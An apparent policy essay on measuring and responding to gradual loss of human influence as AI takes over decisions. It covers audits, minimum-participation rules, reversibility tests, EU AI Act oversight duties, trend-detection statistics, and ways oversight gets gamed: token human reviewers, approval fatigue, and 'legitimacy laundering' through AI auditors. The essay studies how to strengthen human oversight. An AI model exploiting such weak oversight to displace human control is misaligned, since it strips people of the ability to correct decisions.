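All of these methods look for a decline, which assumes that people had substantial influence to begin with. The 2026 essay that questioned whether institutions are "fairly aligned" with human wishes argues that Kulveit and colleagues overstate this initial influence. It says that weak institutions and a declining capacity to understand public affairs predate AI and will help dependence on AI take hold faster. Its evidence includes Gilens and Page's results and a rise in the share of US adults with very low literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. *human empowerment in an ai society* likewise describes disempowerment as already happening, for example under authoritarian governments.

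This evidence is weaker than the essay suggests, because literacy is not the same as influence and the finding that average Americans had no influence has held up poorly under criticism. But the dispute also supports the essay's more basic point, that nobody can assume ordinary Americans had much influence before AI. After more than 20 years of work on an unusually large collection of data, researchers still cannot say how much they had.

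A measure of the average citizen's influence could miss a loss of human control. If a wealthy few made the important decisions in 2000, most people had little power, but humans as a group still had nearly all of it. If AI systems later took over those decisions from the wealthy few, the average citizen's score might not change, because it was already close to zero. Researchers therefore need to track the influence of humans as a whole over time, as well as that of average citizens.

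Trends are harder to read when the starting level is low. On a scale from 0 to 100, a fall from 10 to 5 means people have lost half their influence, but it could easily fall within the margin of error. Setting the first year's level to 100, as many statistics offices do with prices, would make the halving visible, but a society where people had very little influence would then seem to start with a lot of it.

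An analyst who starts the series too late can also blame AI for an older decline. Suppose influence fell steadily from 50 in 1990 to 40 in 2020, then reached 36 in 2030. A series starting in 2020 would show a four-point loss during the spread of AI. But the earlier trend alone would have brought the figure down to about 36.7, so AI would account for less than one point of the loss.

The best remedy is to extend the series back to well before modern AI. An expanded version of Gilens's data contains 2,334 survey questions from 1964 to 2006, so researchers could calculate an American baseline using the same method as for later years. The baseline would have wide margins of error and would describe only one country's government. To measure influence over companies or culture, researchers would first have to find comparable records of what people wanted.

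## Could such measurements prompt action in time?

Even a perfectly accurate record of declining human influence would protect nobody unless someone had to act on it. US banking law, for example, requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Once capital falls to 2% of the bank's assets, they must normally take control of the bank within 90 days. But the rule works only if the figures are timely, and in the 2008 financial crisis many banks still reported adequate capital shortly before they failed.

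### Who would have to act

Suppose a benefits agency processes claims with AI, and its staff can still process them by hand with 95% accuracy. A national audit office could check this every year by switching off the AI for randomly chosen teams. A law could require the auditors to notify parliament and a regulator within 30 days if accuracy without AI fell below 90%. The regulator would then have to stop the agency from using AI for any new kind of claim until its staff passed a repeat test.

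The audit office takes the measurement and issues the warning, and the regulator enforces the response. The agency does none of this itself, because if it tested itself, judged the result and chose the remedy, it could stop the process at any point.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people monitoring an AI system need timely access to the right information, the ability to notice warning signs, and the expertise to interpret them. An audit office would need the same things, including staff who can understand a company's records without the company's help and a legal right to see those records.

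For culture, it is unclear who, if anyone, could respond. If people spent less and less time with each other, no regulator could order them to see their friends, and a government with broad powers to correct the culture would itself threaten people's influence.

### Audits, minimum participation and reversibility

The first of Moon and Boudreaux's four recommendations is to evaluate AI's effects on human agency. Existing evaluations cover AI's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not whether it reduces the number of people who can make a decision or changes which options they see. In June 2026 RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

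Auditors would have to test the model in a particular job, because one ministry might use it to draft letters and another to decide claims. For example, a lending committee could review the same 200 applications with and without an AI shortlist. Halfway through each review, the auditors would tell the committee to favour first-time buyers. If this led to 30 more loans for first-time buyers without the AI but only five more with it, the committee would have lost most of its ability to change who gets loans. An audit like this could prevent a bad deployment, but it could not detect the loss of skills that take years to fade.

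Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, military operations and critical infrastructure. Each minimum would depend on what the area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the human share of decisive coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

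Requiring a minimum number of people is not enough if they have no time to think. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using an AI targeting system in an active conflict spent as little as 20 seconds on an output before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. At that speed, one person can approve 1,000 decisions in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same decisions would take about a month of full-time work. A useful threshold would therefore require human approval and also limit how many decisions each person handles.

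The third recommendation is long-term tracking, and the fourth is to test whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. Moon and Boudreaux say restoring it would require keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. The benefits office described earlier handled 300 claims a day with AI and 40 without, so it would need seven or eight times as many staff to keep up without AI. A full test would cover where those people would come from, how long they would take to train, and whether the office could still get its records out of the supplier's system.

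Organisations could each pass such a test and still be unable to recover at the same time, since ten agencies might all plan to hire the same 500 retired caseworkers. The supply of experts could also shrink. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn, but good advice from AI agents gives them less reason to. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good and create a tipping point. This result is theoretical, but it suggests testing reversibility across a whole profession as well as in single organisations.

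### What European law already requires

The European Union has the closest existing rules. Its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a company can add a person who merely rubber-stamps the output. It argues that the newer AI Act demands more because it requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

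The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. *Article 26* adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

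These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original start date was August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed it because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

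The Act covers systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. One of the Act's former negotiators said that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely, and a member of the European Parliament warned that companies now have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

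The Act also has a reporting duty. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, a law firm's guide, gives suppliers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a legal reference page, lists what counts as one:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
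- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A slow loss of influence would rarely qualify, because it has no date and no single system causes it. Article 14 has a similar gap. It protects health, safety and rights one system at a time, so every system could comply while people's combined influence declined. But the Act does provide useful parts of a warning system, such as national authorities, a reporting deadline and a duty to appoint competent overseers. Regulators could build on these by testing the overseers and publishing the results every year.

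### How long a decline takes to detect

Suppose an indicator of human influence falls by one point a year, and random error in each annual reading has a standard deviation of two points. About a third of readings will then be off by more than two points, which is twice the yearly decline. A statistician would fit a straight line through the readings. The standard error of its slope, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated trend, is

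SE = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the standard deviation of one reading and n is the number of annual readings. A common rule is to take a trend seriously once the estimate is at least twice its standard error. The last column shows the probability that the estimated decline will pass this test, if the office already knows how large the random errors are.

| Annual readings | Standard error of the trend | True trend ÷ standard error | Chance of detecting the decline |
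|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 89% |

The true trend takes six readings, or five years, to exceed twice its standard error. At that point the office still has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. The office would have to wait seven years to be reasonably confident of an alarm.

AI use could change a lot in that time. The expert panel described earlier expected the share of US working hours assisted by AI to roughly quadruple by 2030. That whole increase could therefore happen before an office that started measuring in 2025 knew whether influence was falling. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where people might not notice small losses of human control until they had already given up their authority.

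Monthly readings would provide twelve times as much data as annual ones but might only halve the time needed to detect a trend. If each monthly reading had the same random error as an annual one, and the errors were independent, the trend would reach twice its standard error after two and a half years instead of five.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A scandal that temporarily lowers trust in government will affect several months of survey answers. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of environmental data, shows that the time needed to detect a trend depends on how large the errors are and how long they persist. If 80% of each month's error carried over into the next, monthly readings would take nearly five years to reveal the decline, almost as long as annual ones. They would still reveal a sudden drop much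 sooner than annual readings would.

More accurate readings would be a better investment. Halving the random error would cut the wait from five years to three, although a survey normally needs four times as many respondents to do that. An office could also accept weaker evidence and raise an alarm whenever the decline exceeded one standard error. The true trend would reach that threshold after three years, but about one in six stable institutions would trigger a false alarm. That might be acceptable if the alarm led only to an inspection. The office could keep the stricter test for disruptive responses, such as making an agency stop using a system.

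Delays in responding can matter even more than delays in detection. Suppose the yearly loss starts at one point and doubles every year. The office would probably detect it after three years, when people had lost seven points in total. If a new law took three more years to have any effect, the total loss would reach 63 points. Such a delay would not be unusual, since the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems will start more than three years after the Act entered into force. A government could save far more time by agreeing in advance what to do than by buying better data.

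### Competition punishes those who keep people involved

Suppose human review costs a lender $4 per loan. If only one lender pays for it, a rival can charge $4 less and take its customers. If a regulator requires review from every lender, borrowers may pay up to $4 more, but neither lender gains by dropping it. This solves the problem within one market, but not if borrowers can go to a foreign lender that the rule doesn't cover. A common rule is even less help with armies, which have no common regulator.

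Competition puts much less pressure on a benefits agency or a court, since claimants and defendants cannot usually choose another. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that even governments will bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive. Officials who no longer make decisions lose the ability to challenge the AI, which makes further delegation look sensible. Sahoo's model represents this by multiplying people's capacity to challenge AI decisions each year by

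1 − δD − α

where D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the loss from delegation, and α is an extra loss that applies only if people do not use their capacity. With Sahoo's main estimates of 8% for δ and 9% for α, full delegation without practice would destroy more than half of the capacity in four years.

In the simulations, people reach a point of no return after about 18 years. Formal ways to challenge decisions, combined with rules that protect attention for important problems, delay it to about 25 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo therefore proposes protecting budgets for long-term institutions and always reserving some decisions for human deliberation.

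The dates are not reliable, because the point of no return comes after between 8 and 50 years depending on the assumed rates of loss. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall, and it is unsurprising that a point of no return exists under all the assumptions. As real-world support, the paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which it describes as a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The argument that unused skills fade is still plausible, but it does not depend on this model.

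Practice may also reduce output much less than reviewing every decision would. If the benefits office switched off its AI one day in every 50, it would process 260 fewer claims out of 15,000, a loss of less than 2%. An organisation under heavy competitive pressure could probably accept that loss, even if it could not have a human decide every case. The tests would show whether one day in 50 is enough to keep people competent.

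### The people who must respond may be losing power

A warning that people are losing influence over government is of limited use if only the government can act on it. The delay to the AI Act shows how easily a planned protection can be postponed. Soares reports that two campaign groups found that 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Meetings show access rather than influence, and late standards were a real problem. But if legislators can postpone a rule before it takes effect, it gives limited protection against those who benefit from the delay.

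One reply is to commit early, while people can still enforce the commitment. Legislators could make permission to use AI in a public service expire after three years unless the service passed a reversibility test. Opponents would then have to win a vote to avoid the test, whereas under ordinary monitoring they could block action by preventing a vote. A determined majority could still repeal the law, but it would be harder to abandon the test quietly.

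The threat of expiry must also be believable. If nobody can process benefits by hand, a government will not switch off the AI and leave millions of people without money. Testing therefore has to start while staff are still competent, and an initial failure should lead to retraining and a halt to further automation, not an immediate shutdown.

Giving more groups the power to act on the measurements would help too. Courts could let citizens sue when an agency skips a required test, and unions could bargain for the right to see the results. Insurers could charge more to companies that cannot operate without one supplier's AI. These groups could all lose influence eventually, but probably not at the same time, and a single captured regulator could no longer block every response.

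### People who only sign

The simplest way to game a measure of human participation is to add people who sign whatever the software recommends, much as the bank described earlier paid employees to click "approve". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the use of a "human in the loop" as reassurance, and asks what people will know about decisions that fall outside GDPR protection because a person took part. If a token reviewer is enough to take a decision outside that protection, scoring human participation could create an incentive to add one, even though this would reduce the applicant's legal protection.

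Reviewers can end up approving whatever they are shown, even when nobody intends it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying close attention. They also warn that poor oversight could carry over into AI systems trained on human feedback. They recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular work that preserves their expertise.

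*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several checks that are harder to satisfy with signatures alone. Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and have a manageable workload, and a sample of the cases where they agreed should be audited. Written reasons have become a weak check, since AI can write convincing ones in seconds. Recording the first judgement is much better, because it shows how strongly the AI influences reviewers. If they are right about 15 of 20 difficult cases on their own, but only about six after seeing wrong recommendations, then those recommendations led them to get about nine more cases wrong.

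| Measure | Easy way to improve the score | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of human approvals | Hire people to approve everything | Limit each person's caseload and record their first judgement |
| Override rate | Reverse a few decisions at random | Check whether the overrides corrected real errors |
| Written reasons | Have AI write them | Question reviewers in person about a random sample |
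| Share of planted errors caught | Warn reviewers before a test | Let outsiders plant errors without notice |
| Performance with the AI switched off | Keep one skilled team for the tests | Choose teams at random, without notice |
| Effect of changed instructions | Prepare the system for expected changes | Let outsiders choose the changes |

The hardest measures to game are those where giving people real control is the easiest way to score well. If auditors can switch off the AI for any team on any day, an agency has to keep most of its teams competent. Auditors can also change the instructions and see whether decisions change, a test that is hard to fake and comes closest to measuring influence itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a similar condition "tracking", meaning that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. But both tests interrupt real work, so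 auditors can't run them nearly as often as they can count approvals.

Governments can game the numbers as well. A ministry that promised human approval of every major decision could reclassify most decisions as minor, or split one large contract into 50 small ones. It could also appoint a friendlier head of the statistics office. Publishing the old definition alongside any new one would expose some of this, and so would giving universities and journalists enough data to repeat the calculations.

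### When a reassuring index does harm

A flat index may only mean that the data are too poor to reveal a decline. In the example with six annual readings, the margin of error on the trend is about one point a year in either direction, so an estimate of no change would be compatible with a loss of almost ten points over a decade. If newspapers reported this as "no loss of human influence", the index would make people less careful without good reason. An office could reduce this risk by publishing the largest decline its data cannot rule out.

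An official process can reassure people in the same way. Sahoo describes "legitimacy laundering", in which people can object to AI decisions and auditors appear to review their objections, but the auditors are also AI systems and almost no objection succeeds. Confidence in the process then helps institutions delegate even more. Measuring the share of objections that change a decision would help expose this, especially if human reviewers separately checked a sample of the rejected ones.

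An index that nobody uses may do less damage than one that people trust too much, but ministers could still cite it as proof that they are dealing with the problem. Even so, a neglected index could later supply the baseline for a reversibility test, because nobody can go back and measure how well people worked before AI.
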